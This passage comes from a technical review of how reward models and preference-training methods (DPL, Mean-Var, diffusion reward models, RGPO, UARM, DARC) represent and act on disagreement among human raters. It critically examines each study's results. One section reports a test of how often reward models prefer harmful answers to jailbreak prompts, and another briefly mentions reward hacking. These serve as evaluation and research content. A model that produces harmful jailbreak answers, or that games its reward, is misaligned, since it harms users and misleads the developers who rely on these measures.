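| Most common rating, ties broken at random | up to 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | up to 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | roughly 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues report that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did (0.242 versus 0.158). They conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

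Dataset size could also explain the result, because training on every rating supplied about three times as many labels. The researchers gave demographic groups equal amounts of data in another experiment, but they describe no such step in this one. Using one rating per answer should keep roughly the same mix of opinions with a third of the data, yet its effect was 40 percent smaller than that of using every rating, which suggests that quantity matters. Unanimous ratings may also have done poorly more because there were so few of them than because they left out dissent.

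Quantity can't fully explain the 53 percent, though, because mean ratings also supply one label per answer and achieved almost the same reduction as the full set. Unless the mean and majority methods yielded very different numbers of usable preference pairs, most of the advantage over majority voting comes from something else. A likely cause is that three people rating on a five-point scale will often choose three different points, and the tie-break then picks one of them at random. That would explain why the majority method did barely better than using a single rater.

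The success of mean ratings also weakens the paper's interpretation. A rounded mean hides the split just as a majority label does, since a 1 and a 5 become a 3. In both of the best methods, every rating influences the result. The experiment is therefore good evidence against discarding ratings, but little evidence that training on the disagreement itself helps. Its measure of success adds little support for that claim, because a lower toxicity score counts as an improvement regardless of which raters would have agreed with it.

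The other experiments in the study varied the scale, the raters and the training method. Reducing the five-point scale to three points shrank the drop in toxicity from 0.242 to 0.225, and a binary scale shrank it to 0.198. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. These differences are smaller than the 0.084 gap between training on every rating and training on the majority vote. The training method had a larger effect. When the team trained for both qualities at once, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) by only 0.020. The study used little data and small models, so this result may not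 carry over to the large training runs in which developers use GRPO.

### The case for a single verdict

A developer that releases one chatbot needs one policy for the friend question. If that policy preserves the raters' proportions, the chatbot randomly advises telling her 60 percent of the time and staying out of it 40 percent of the time, so a user who asks twice could get opposite advice. If users' opinions divide as the raters' do, and the chatbot cannot tell who holds which, always advising users to tell her matches the view of 60 percent of them, while random advice matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent.

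Averaging also works well when disagreement behaves like noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average value if the variation between raters is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer, under a mild further condition. Misclicks and small lapses of attention may come close to meeting these conditions. The Pell Grant example does not, because the value of the grant information varies far more between customers than the value of the other content.

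Voting is still a recognised way to settle disagreements over values, as in Coyne's authority account of raters. But people who accept election results usually know what they are voting on and which rule will decide the outcome. Raters paid to compare two answers know neither, and the developer who chose the answers may not realise that the training amounts to a Borda count.

The developer could make that choice deliberately. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a model can first learn the share of raters who prefer each answer in every pair, and then a separate voting rule can pick the winner. One such rule, Copeland's, ranks each answer by the number of rivals it beats by majority minus the number that beat it. In the example with the anonymous note, it would choose A, which beats both other answers.

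## Reward models that predict a spread of ratings

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. It could predict that some raters will give the advice to tell the friend a 5 and others will give it a 2, while almost everyone will give a bland answer a 3. A small gap between two single scores doesn't show whether raters disagree or are merely indifferent. Developers can apply a distributional model to answers that nobody has rated, which Zhang and colleagues consider cheaper than collecting several votes on every preference pair.

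### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed an early family of these models under the name distributional preference learning (DPL). Their mean-and-variance version outputs two numbers for each answer: a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely scores vary around the mean. Together they define a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, over the scores that the answer would get in different hidden contexts, for example from different raters. The chance of a vote for A is the chance that a score drawn from A's curve is higher than one drawn from B's:

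P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If A's mean is 1 point above B's and both standard deviations are 1, the formula gives A 76 percent of the votes. If both standard deviations are 3, it gives A only 59 percent. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer the rater chose, as Bradley–Terry training does with single scores.

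The categorical version outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of evenly spaced values, so its spread can have two peaks, unlike a bell curve. To predict how likely a rater is to choose response A over response B, it adds the probabilities of all combinations in which A's value is higher, plus half the probability of a tie.

To measure how much hidden context a whole dataset contains, Siththaranjan and colleagues borrow a statistic from regression:

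r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance)

The variance of the means measures how much scores differ between answers, and the average predicted variance measures how much they differ for the same answer. An r² near 1 therefore means that the text of the answers explains almost all the variation in scores.

The researchers tested DPL on the Anthropic dataset that mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with ones made for harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the mixture. With the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions r² was lowest on the mixture, which reflects the conflict between the two sets of instructions even though the models had no labels for them. But developers can only compare r² values from the same version, because 0.53 was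 the mean-and-variance result for the mixture and the categorical result for harmlessness alone.

The team then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They paired a safe answer with a harmful one for each prompt and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. For ordinary prompts, they also used pairs of answers and measured how often each model gave the higher score to the one raters found more helpful.

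| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
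| Categorical DPL, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness resisted jailbreaks best but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. DPL's mean scores did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary single score. DPL did better only when the researchers scored each answer at the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution. A harmful answer that rates well for helpfulness but terribly for harmlessness has a very low 1st percentile, whatever its mean.

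This is good evidence that DPL can find a conflict between two sets of instructions. Disagreement about infidelity among raters who follow the same instructions may be harder to detect, because their votes don't divide neatly into two halves collected for different purposes.

### Learning from the strength of each vote

DPL's training rule uses only the winner of each comparison, so it ignores ties and treats "significantly better" and "slightly better" alike. Zhang and colleagues' Mean-Var model also learns from how strongly each rater preferred an answer. It works in four steps.

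1. The model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of the two answers.
2. These give a bell curve for the difference between a rater's scores for A and B. Its mean is μ(A) − μ(B), and its variance is σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B). The correlation ρ allows for the fact that a rater who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other. The researchers set it to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1.
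3. Fixed cut-points divide the curve into five labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything higher as a significant preference for A. The same cut-points apply in reverse for B.
4. The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of raters who will choose that label. Training reduces the KL divergence between the predicted shares and the actual ones.

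Suppose two of four raters call A significantly better, one calls it slightly better, and one calls B significantly better. The model then learns from the share of raters at each point on the five-point scale: 50, 25, 0, 0 and 25 percent.

To find contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues calculate |μ(A) − μ(B)| − λ(σ(A) + σ(B)), where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the ratings predicted for each response. They treat a low value as a sign of conflict because it means the gap between the means is small relative to the spread. They chose the weight λ using 500 further examples.

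Their other design is a classifier that predicts what share of raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It needs individual raters' scores, so they could train it only on HelpSteer2. The classifier ranks answers by expected score. To gauge conflict between raters, it multiplies the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. This product is highest, at 0.25, when half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5.

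### How well the models find contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues gave these models the AUROC test that the single-score models had failed. The test measures how well a model ranks contested pairs above agreed ones, with guessing scoring 0.5 and better ranking scoring higher. A pair counted as contested only if there were significant preferences on both sides. Accuracy is the share of individual votes that the model predicted correctly, so no model can exceed 60 percent on a pair with a 6 to 4 split.

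| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score models | 0.64–0.66 | 0.40–0.49 | 0.67–0.68 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Mean and variance, DPL's training rule | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Mean-Var | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The two new designs were better than the single-score models at finding contested pairs and about as accurate at predicting votes. The mean-and-variance model with DPL's training rule lost a lot of accuracy. Missing information is a hard explanation to support, because the Bradley–Terry model reached 0.65 on MultiPref with every vote. The loss also conflicts with Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment, where the same rule did not reduce accuracy. The problem may lie in how this particular model trained.

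An AUROC of 0.65 is still weak. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs, of which 150 are strongly contested, and the classifier's conflict measure follows two bell curves of equal width, one for contested pairs and one for the rest. To catch half of the contested pairs, or 75, the developer would have to flag about 325 pairs, 250 of them false alarms. Flagging 325 pairs at random would catch about 49 contested ones, 26 fewer than the classifier.

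The scores are also imprecise. Each test set had only 500 pairs, so roughly 55 were contested in MultiPref and 75 in HelpSteer2. The margin of error is about 7 or 8 points either way, so Mean-Var's 0.58 on HelpSteer2 is barely distinguishable from guessing.

One of the single-score models is also a stronger baseline than it first appears. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 0.40 on MultiPref when a small gap counted as the sign of conflict. If a large gap counted instead, it would score 0.60, close to Mean-Var's 0.62. It would be unfair to choose the direction after seeing the result, and the single-score models that Zhang and colleagues trained would gain much less from the reversal. Still, answers that sharply divide raters probably differ in some obvious way, and Mean-Var may partly be detecting that difference.

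### Why votes for a winner cannot fix the spread

A model that predicts both a mean and a spread can fit the same votes with many combinations of the two. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60 percent of the time. A mean gap of 0.25 fits that result if the standard deviation of the difference between the scores is 1. A mean gap of 2.5 fits it equally well if the standard deviation is 10, because the predicted vote share depends only on the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean.

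The multiplier could differ for each prompt, since raters only compare answers to the same prompt. If the friend question and the necklace question both split raters 60 to 40, a record of winners doesn't show whether one split reflects wider differences than the other. The categorical version of DPL has a similar problem, because the same votes can result whichever answer is the divisive one. If B always gets a middling score, and A gets a high score from 60 percent of raters and a low one from the rest, A wins 60 percent of the time. A also wins 60 percent of the time if A always gets the middling score, and B gets a low score from 60 percent of raters and a high one from the rest.

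The strength of each vote provides part of the missing information. The table below applies Mean-Var's cut-points to the two explanations for the 60 percent.

| Label | Gap 0.25, standard deviation 1 | Gap 2.5, standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 11% | 54% |
| A slightly better | 30% | 4% |
| Tie | 37% | 4% |
| B slightly better | 19% | 4% |
| B significantly better | 4% | 34% |

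The first column describes raters who could hardly choose, and the second describes two firmly opposed groups. Graded votes can therefore distinguish indifference from conflict, which probably helps explain why Mean-Var did better than the model with DPL's training rule. But they describe only the difference between two answers, so they can't show how much of the spread comes from each answer.

Fang and colleagues propose to fix both numbers with two anchors, which are yes-or-no questions about each answer by itself. The first asks whether the answer clears a low bar, τ₁, and the second whether it clears a high bar, τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the shares answering yes, then

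σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

For example, suppose the low bar is 2 and the high bar is 4. If 84 percent of raters think the answer clears the low bar and 16 percent think it clears the high one, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 60 and 40 percent, the mean is still 3, but the standard deviation is about 3.9.

The researchers trained small Llama models on four datasets with split votes, using the share of raters who preferred each answer instead of a majority label. They compared models with anchors to a plain mean-and-variance model and to Bradley–Terry models. On RewardBench, a public test for reward models, the plain mean-and-variance model with 3 billion parameters, trained on MultiPref, picked the right answer 73 percent of the time, while the three anchored versions scored between 78 and 82 percent. Anchors also weakened the strong correlation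 between predicted means and predicted spreads. In a test with a smaller model, using half of the anchor labels gave nearly the full benefit.

Results were weaker on PPE Preference, a benchmark of human preferences. With the same training data, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3 percent, and a version with anchors from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2 percent. With another dataset, HelpSteer3, the anchored versions beat the ordinary model by up to about 2 points.

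These results are harder to interpret because no rater answered the two questions that produce the anchor labels. Fang and colleagues instead took scores from a public reward model called Skywork or from two DeepSeek judges, and set the bars at a low and a high point in the distribution of those scores. The anchored models were therefore trained on labels from stronger systems, while the models they were compared with were not, which could explain much of the gain on RewardBench. The proof also assumes that anchor labels come from the same spread of opinion as the votes. One system's score can set a scale, but it does not directly measure how far apart raters are. Collecting the anchor answers from several raters would match the theory much better, but would require more ratings.

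### Two camps or general doubt

Even a perfectly measured variance can't show whether raters form two camps. Suppose ten raters score an answer, and five give it a 2 and five give it a 4. Ten other raters score a different answer and give it one 1, one 2, six 3s, one 4 and one 5. Both answers have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, but raters split into two camps over the first, while most gave the second a 3. A model that predicts only a mean and a variance would produce the same bell curve for both, with its peak at 3, even though nobody gave the first answer a 3.

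The five-way classifier can represent the difference, but its measure of conflict, which multiplies the share of 1s by the share of 5s, ranks the two answers in the wrong order. The first answer has no 1s or 5s, so it scores zero. The second has one of each, so it scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The measure works when raters use the ends of the scale but misses disagreement between more moderate camps.

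*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) predicts a spread of scores without assuming a fixed shape, so the spread can have any number of peaks. It starts from an existing reward model, which turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. A small network uses those numbers to turn random noise into a set of scores for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, removing the noise in ten steps. Repeating this with fresh noise gives different scores, and 32 repetitions form the predicted spread.

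The researchers first looked for separate peaks in human ratings. In HelpSteer2, 28 percent of answers had helpfulness ratings in separated clusters, and 24 percent had both low and high ratings. They conclude that ratings often cluster when raters disagree. But with so few ratings per answer, clusters can appear by chance. Suppose raters' opinions have a single peak, with 40 percent giving a 3, 20 percent each a 2 and a 4, and 10 percent each a 1 and a 5. Three random ratings will then have at least one unused point on the scale between them about 40 percent of the time.

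They then compared the model's predictions with the actual spread of ratings. One of their three measures was the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. For helpfulness, the average distance was 0.80 points for the diffusion model and 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall spread for every answer. For correctness, the diffusion model also had the smaller Wasserstein distance, but the baseline did slightly better on the other two measures. The comparison shows that the model adapts its predictions to the answer, at least for helpfulness. It doesn't show that allowing several peaks helps, because it didn't include a bell curve fitted to each answer or a five-way classifier.

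The number of predicted peaks was only a rough guide to disagreement among raters. The model predicted several peaks for 63 percent of the answers that had both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38 percent of those whose ratings were at most one point apart. Given how common each kind of answer is in HelpSteer2, nearly half of the answers with several predicted peaks would have ratings at most one point apart, and about a third would have both low and high ratings.

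The diffusion model averaged 66.2 on five benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better answer, compared with 66.1 for an existing model that predicts a bell curve. The best single-score model of similar size reached 76.9 with far more training data. Shapes more flexible than a bell curve seem to add little accuracy in picking the better answer, and their main appeal is that they describe disagreement more faithfully.

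Other designs can also represent several peaks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one that reads the probability of each rating directly from a language model's output, and claims that this captures disagreement among raters. However, the training data are pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer, and the paper's own analysis shows that training pushes chosen answers towards the top rating and rejected ones towards the bottom. A model that can represent two groups of raters may still learn nothing about them from data that record only which answer was chosen.

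### Why an ensemble can agree when people don't

Other research measures estimation uncertainty, which comes from too little data. The most common tool is an ensemble, a group of reward models that start from different random settings and train on the same votes. If their scores for an answer differ widely, there was too little data to score it reliably.

Suppose five reward models train on thousands of individual votes about infidelity, and 60 percent of the votes favour response A, which advises telling the friend, over response B. Each model minimises its Bradley–Terry loss by scoring A about 0.41 above B. Because all five reach the same gap, the ensemble shows no uncertainty about a question that divides people 60 to 40. If the developer trained on majority labels instead, all five could score A far above B.

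A Bayesian reward model shows the same thing in its mathematics. It treats the weights that turn an answer into a score as uncertain and calculates how much the votes have narrowed them down. In a common version, where z is the list of numbers by which a language model represents the prompt and answer, the uncertainty of the score is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = λI + the sum over all votes of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

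Here z⁺ belongs to the winning answer and z⁻ to the losing one, I is the identity matrix, and λ reflects how tightly the model restricts the weights before it has any data. Swapping the winner and loser reverses the sign of z⁺ − z⁻, but multiplying the difference by itself removes the sign. The uncertainty therefore depends on which answers raters have compared and how often, not on which one they chose, so it is the same after a 10 to 0 vote as after a 6 to 4 vote.

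In *RewardUQ*, Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) compared this Bayesian design with two kinds of ensemble and a method that randomly switches off parts of one model to imitate an ensemble. They trained each on three preference datasets, starting from language models of various sizes. The Bayesian design led in most settings but fell behind one of the ensembles on the UltraFeedback dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method, and the designs that leave the language model unchanged gained most from starting with a model already trained to judge answers.

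The comparison doesn't show which method finds contested items, and the team didn't intend it to. *RewardUQ* attributes all variation between votes to the random element in the Bradley–Terry formula and treats the underlying reward as a fixed but imperfectly known number. Its ranking score favours confidence when a model picks the labelled winner and penalises confidence when it picks the loser. A model can therefore get full credit on a contested pair for being certain that the majority is right.

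The two kinds of uncertainty can be separated if several models each predict a probability. Code a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0. The total variance of a vote is then

variance of the models' predictions + average variance within each prediction

The first part is estimation uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement the models predict among raters. If two models both predict that 60 percent of raters will choose A on the friend question, the first part is zero and the second is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Now suppose that on a question about a rare drug, one model predicts 95 percent and the other 25 percent. Their average is still 60 percent and the total variance is still 0.24, but a little over half of it (0.1225) comes from the difference between the models.

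### What a predicted spread costs

Ratings are usually the largest cost. MultiPref collected four votes on each of about 10,000 pairs. The same number of votes could have covered about 40,000 pairs once each, and a single-score model might have learned more from the wider coverage. A developer who wants to predict disagreement has to collect several votes per pair, at least for part of the data, and store each vote separately. Mean-Var also needs ties and strengths of preference, and the classifier needs individual scores, so neither can be trained on data that records only which response won.

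With richer ratings, the classifier would learn to count the difference between strict and lenient raters as disagreement, even when they prefer the same answer. Having raters compare answers in pairs avoids much of this problem, but they may still differ in what they call "significantly" better.

These models can also take more compute to run. An ensemble needs several sets of predictions, and the diffusion model needs many samples. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the public test, the main diffusion model scored 65.6 percent with 32 samples and 56.5 percent with one. The score of a second version, trained on preference pairs, dropped by just over a point with one sample instead of 32.

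Finally, the developer has to check whether the predicted percentages are accurate. AUROC tests only whether a model ranks contested pairs above agreed ones, so a model could score well while predicting 90 to 10 wherever raters split 60 to 40. To check calibration, the developer needs a further set of pairs, each rated by several new raters. The developer can then group the pairs for which the model predicts that about 60 percent of raters will prefer one answer, and see whether that answer gets about 60 percent of the votes. If the chatbot's users differ from the original raters, the new raters should resemble the users, because otherwise the check won't show whether the percentages are accurate for them.

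## Training rules that act on predicted disagreement

A developer who knows that raters split 6 to 4 on the friend question must still decide how to use that in training. Some methods give contested pairs less influence on the policy. Others lower the reward for answers that divide raters, which favors less divisive ones. Either approach can use stored votes or the spread of ratings that a reward model predicts.

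### Weighting pairs by rater reliability

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that standard training treats a 3 to 2 vote the same as a 5 to 0 vote. Their alternative, reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), first estimates how reliable each rater is. With no answer key to check against, they assume that every pair has a hidden true verdict: A is better, B is better, or they tie. Each rater has a table, called a confusion matrix, that gives the probability of each vote under each true verdict. An algorithm called expectation–maximization then alternates between two steps.

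1. It uses the current confusion matrices to calculate how probable each verdict is for every pair. The probability of a verdict is proportional to its overall frequency, multiplied by the probability that each rater would have voted as they did if that verdict were true.
2. It uses those probabilities to update the confusion matrices, by counting how often each rater gave each vote when each verdict was probably true.

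Once the estimates converge, a rater's reliability score is the average of their probabilities of voting correctly when A is better, when B is better, and when the two tie. RGPO labels each pair with its most probable verdict and drops the pairs labelled as ties.

RGPO then weights the remaining pairs by how far reliable raters agree. It ignores tie votes here and adds up the reliability scores on each side. If p is one side's share of the total, then

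s = 1 − H(p), with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(s/λ))

Training multiplies each pair's DPO penalty by a weight that rises with rater agreement. The weight depends on H(p), the entropy of the vote, which is 0 when raters are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. The constant λ sets how sharply the weight rises.

With ten equally reliable raters and a λ of 1, a 10 to 0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 6 to 4 vote gets 0.51. The weight never falls below 0.5, so a contested pair keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one. Both pairs also get the same label, so training still pushes A's score above B's without limit, only more slowly for the contested pair. Training on every vote would instead move the predicted probability that A is preferred toward 60 percent.

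Huang and colleagues trained two small open models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO, with and without RGPO. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, benchmarks in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. RGPO improved most of the results, usually by a few points or less, and made some slightly worse. The largest gains came with SimPO. Training on HelpSteer2 with SimPO cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard from 36.9 to 6.1 percent without RGPO, and to 26.1 percent with it.

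The researchers also removed each part of RGPO in turn. The table gives win rates for the Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Weighting by agreement did almost nothing without the reliability estimates. Those estimates change some labels and remove many more pairs. On MultiPref, the share of pairs labelled as ties, which both versions drop, rose from 12 to 29 percent. The researchers also tried a more drastic weighting, using s itself as the weight, which would reduce a 6 to 4 pair to about 0.03. The adjusted AlpacaEval score was 35.5 percent, almost identical to plain DPO's, which they attribute to the weaker training signal overall. The experiment offers little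 evidence that giving contested pairs less weight helps by itself, and an LLM judge's approval doesn't show whether the model handles contested questions any better.

The tie label also fails to distinguish indifference from disagreement. If five raters firmly favour telling the friend and five firmly favour staying out of it, RGPO can treat the answers as equally good, although no rater thought so.

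### How a consistent minority scores

Suppose ten raters compare hundreds of pairs of answers to questions about infidelity. Six always vote for telling and four always vote for staying out of it, and each kind of advice appears first half the time. If the algorithm starts from the vote shares, it gives "tell" a 60 percent chance of being the true verdict on every pair. In its first update, it then estimates that the six raters are right 60 percent of the time and the other four 40 percent.

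In the next round the odds in favour of "tell" rise to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. A vote for staying out of it now counts as evidence for telling, because it comes from someone rated as usually wrong. Within a few rounds the six have an estimated accuracy of nearly 100 percent and the four of nearly zero, leaving aside accuracy on ties, which can't be estimated from these votes. On that measure the four carry almost no weight, and a 6 to 4 pair counts as almost unanimous. A method meant to weaken training on contested pairs would then train strongly on this one.

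The majority's size is the only thing in the votes that favours it. The statistical model would fit the votes equally well if the four were always right and the six always wrong, so the model's starting point determines which group becomes the standard.

Real datasets would usually dilute this effect, because raters judge many topics. Suppose infidelity makes up a fifth of the pairs, and every rater matches the inferred verdict 85 percent of the time on the rest. Overall, the six would match the verdict 88 percent of the time and the four 68 percent. That would still reduce the four raters' influence by about a quarter on every subject, including drug doses.

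Huang and colleagues didn't test for this. They write that the hidden verdict isn't meant to force a single objectively correct answer, but their formulas count every departure from it as a rater's error. On MultiPref, they attribute the lowest scores mainly to raters who judged very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the record instead. The resulting six "raters" stand in for roughly 1,000 people, which makes it impossible to tell a careless person from a dissenting one.

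Discounting the four would be reasonable under Coyne's extension account if the designers would tell the friend, but not if the raters represent a population. A developer could check whether low-scoring raters agree with one another. If they do, they are more likely to share a conviction than to be careless, because careless people rarely make the same mistakes.

### Shrinking updates when the reward is uncertain

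Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, intervene later, while the policy is learning from a reward model. Their method, UARM, modifies GRPO, which turns the reward of each answer in a group into an advantage:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Pan and colleagues worry that one unreliable reward can distort the advantages of the whole group. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip and the policy writes four answers. A bloated answer gets a reward of 20 and a good short one gets 8, while the group's mean is 9. The bloated answer's advantage is +1.66 and the good one's is −0.15, so training makes the good answer less probable.

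UARM's reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating, which are the values it expects given shares of ratings to fall below. The median serves as the reward. The developer then uses held-out ratings to find how wide the predicted interval must be to contain 90 percent of them. UARM converts the width for each answer into a noise variance, n², and subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of its rewards. The remainder, S, is an estimate of how much the answers really differ, and the new formula is

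adjusted advantage = S / (S + n²) × (r − μ) / √S

Suppose a group's rewards have a variance of 1 and the average noise variance is 0.36, so S is 0.64. Two answers each score 1 point above the mean, and ordinary GRPO gives both an advantage of 1. UARM gives 1.10 to the answer with a noise standard deviation of 0.3 and 0.49 to the one with a noise standard deviation of 1. If the average noise variance is larger than the variance of the rewards, S drops almost to zero and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt. This may happen too often because Pan and colleagues divide the width of a 90 percent interval by 1.645. On a bell curve, that width is about 3.3 standard deviations, so their method doubles the estimated noise.

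The interval's width reflects both rater disagreement and estimation uncertainty. Pan and colleagues describe a wide interval as a sign that the reward model is confused, but some of the width comes from people with different views, because the model learns how much ratings vary among answers it treats as similar. The training data have only one score per answer, so the model can't learn how much of the width comes from disagreement.

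The calibration applies to answers like those in the training data, and Pan and colleagues concede that it may fail as the policy changes, which is when they most want a warning. They also prove that the interval becomes accurate for individual answers as data accumulate, but the proof assumes that the ratings have a single peak. Ratings of a contested answer can have more than one, as when six raters give it a 5 and four give it a 2.

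Pan and colleagues claim less reward hacking and better alignment in their abstract, but their experiments test only reward prediction. They measured how much of the variation in ratings their model explained on the half of each test set with the narrowest intervals. On HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, it explained 54 percent, compared with 53 percent for the best existing methods and 36 percent for a model tested on a random half. The intervals do identify answers whose ratings are easier to predict, but Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

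Reducing the weight of contested material, whether the developer applies it to pairs or to updates, can leave the policy's existing tendencies in place. If training barely touches the friend question, a starting model that usually answers "tell her" will probably keep doing so, even though nobody chose that outcome.

### Penalising answers that divide raters

A developer can instead count disagreement against an answer. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this without retraining the model. The model writes several candidate answers to a prompt, and DARC selects one with a formula that favours high ratings but penalises a wide spread in ratings. A developer could also use the formula as a reward during training.

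The formula starts from a pessimistic average. Each rater begins with an equal weight, and an imaginary opponent shifts weight towards the people who like the answer least. The opponent pays a price for moving away from equal weights, measured by the KL divergence. The answer's value is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

V = minimum over q of [Σ qᵢRᵢ + (1/α) × Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)]

Here Rᵢ is rater i's rating, pᵢ is the original weight, qᵢ is the new weight, and α is a positive number that sets the degree of caution. Calculus gives the opponent's best choice, which makes qᵢ proportional to pᵢe^(−αRᵢ). With an α of 1, each point lower on the scale multiplies a rater's weight by about 2.7. Putting these weights back into the formula gives

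V = −(1/α) × ln(Σ pᵢe^(−αRᵢ))

Zou and colleagues call V the entropic value, and "risk premium" is their term for how far V falls below the mean. V approaches the mean as α approaches zero, and moves toward the lowest rating as α grows.

Suppose answer A, which advises telling the friend, gets six 5s and four 2s, for a mean of 3.8. Answer C, which sets out both sides, gets seven 4s and three 3s, for a mean of 3.7. With an α of 1,

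V(A) = −ln(0.6e^(−5) + 0.4e^(−2)) ≈ 2.84

V(C) = −ln(0.7e^(−4) + 0.3e^(−3)) ≈ 3.58

A wins on the mean by 0.1 points, but C wins on the entropic value by 0.74. A's risk premium is 0.96 and C's is 0.12. The four people who gave A a 2 are 40 percent of the raters but get 93 percent of the weight in A's entropic value. The choice switches from A to C when α passes about 0.1, so even mild caution is enough to change it.

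Training would magnify the difference. With a KL weight of 0.1 and equal starting odds, a policy rewarded by the mean would give A rather than C at odds of 2.7 to 1, while one rewarded by the entropic value would give C rather than A at odds of about 1,600 to 1. A distributional reward model could supply the ratings. If it predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the entropic value V is μ − ασ²/2.

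DARC has two variants. One excludes candidates whose risk premium is above a limit. The other selects the candidate with the smallest spread among those whose entropic value is close to the best.

Zou and colleagues also give a statistical reason for caution. When raters disagree widely, a small sample estimates an answer's true mean less reliably, so a developer might rank answers by a lower bound on that mean. The penalty in this bound shrinks as raters are added, and going from 10 raters to 1,000 would cut its main term to a tenth. A's risk premium, by contrast, would stay at 0.96 if the split stayed at 60 to 40. The lower bound therefore accounts for estimation uncertainty, while the entropic value penalises the disagreement itself and needs a different justification.

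### Human scores and a substitute for them

Services rarely have several human ratings for an answer they have just generated, so DARC usually estimates disagreement from a reward model's sensitivity to wording. A language model rewrites each candidate answer several times without changing its meaning, and the reward model scores every version. If the scores vary widely, DARC treats the answer as divisive.

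Zou and colleagues compared this substitute with the spread of scores from five people. The rank correlation was 0.65, or 0.41 after they accounted for answer length and average reward. Of the 100 prompts that the substitute marked as most divisive, 64 were also among the 100 that most divided people. It works better for filtering prompts than for measuring disagreement, and Zou and colleagues describe it as a screening signal. In one case where it failed, rewording changed the reward model's score for an answer to a riddle about overtaking someone in a race, although people gave the answer almost identical ratings. In another, rewording barely changed the scores for a list of children's activities based on famous artworks, although people disagreed about it.

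In the main human evaluation, five people scored each answer from 0 to 10. The baseline picks the candidate with the highest average reward.

| Prompts | Selection rule | Mean score | Spread between raters | Mean on the worst tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
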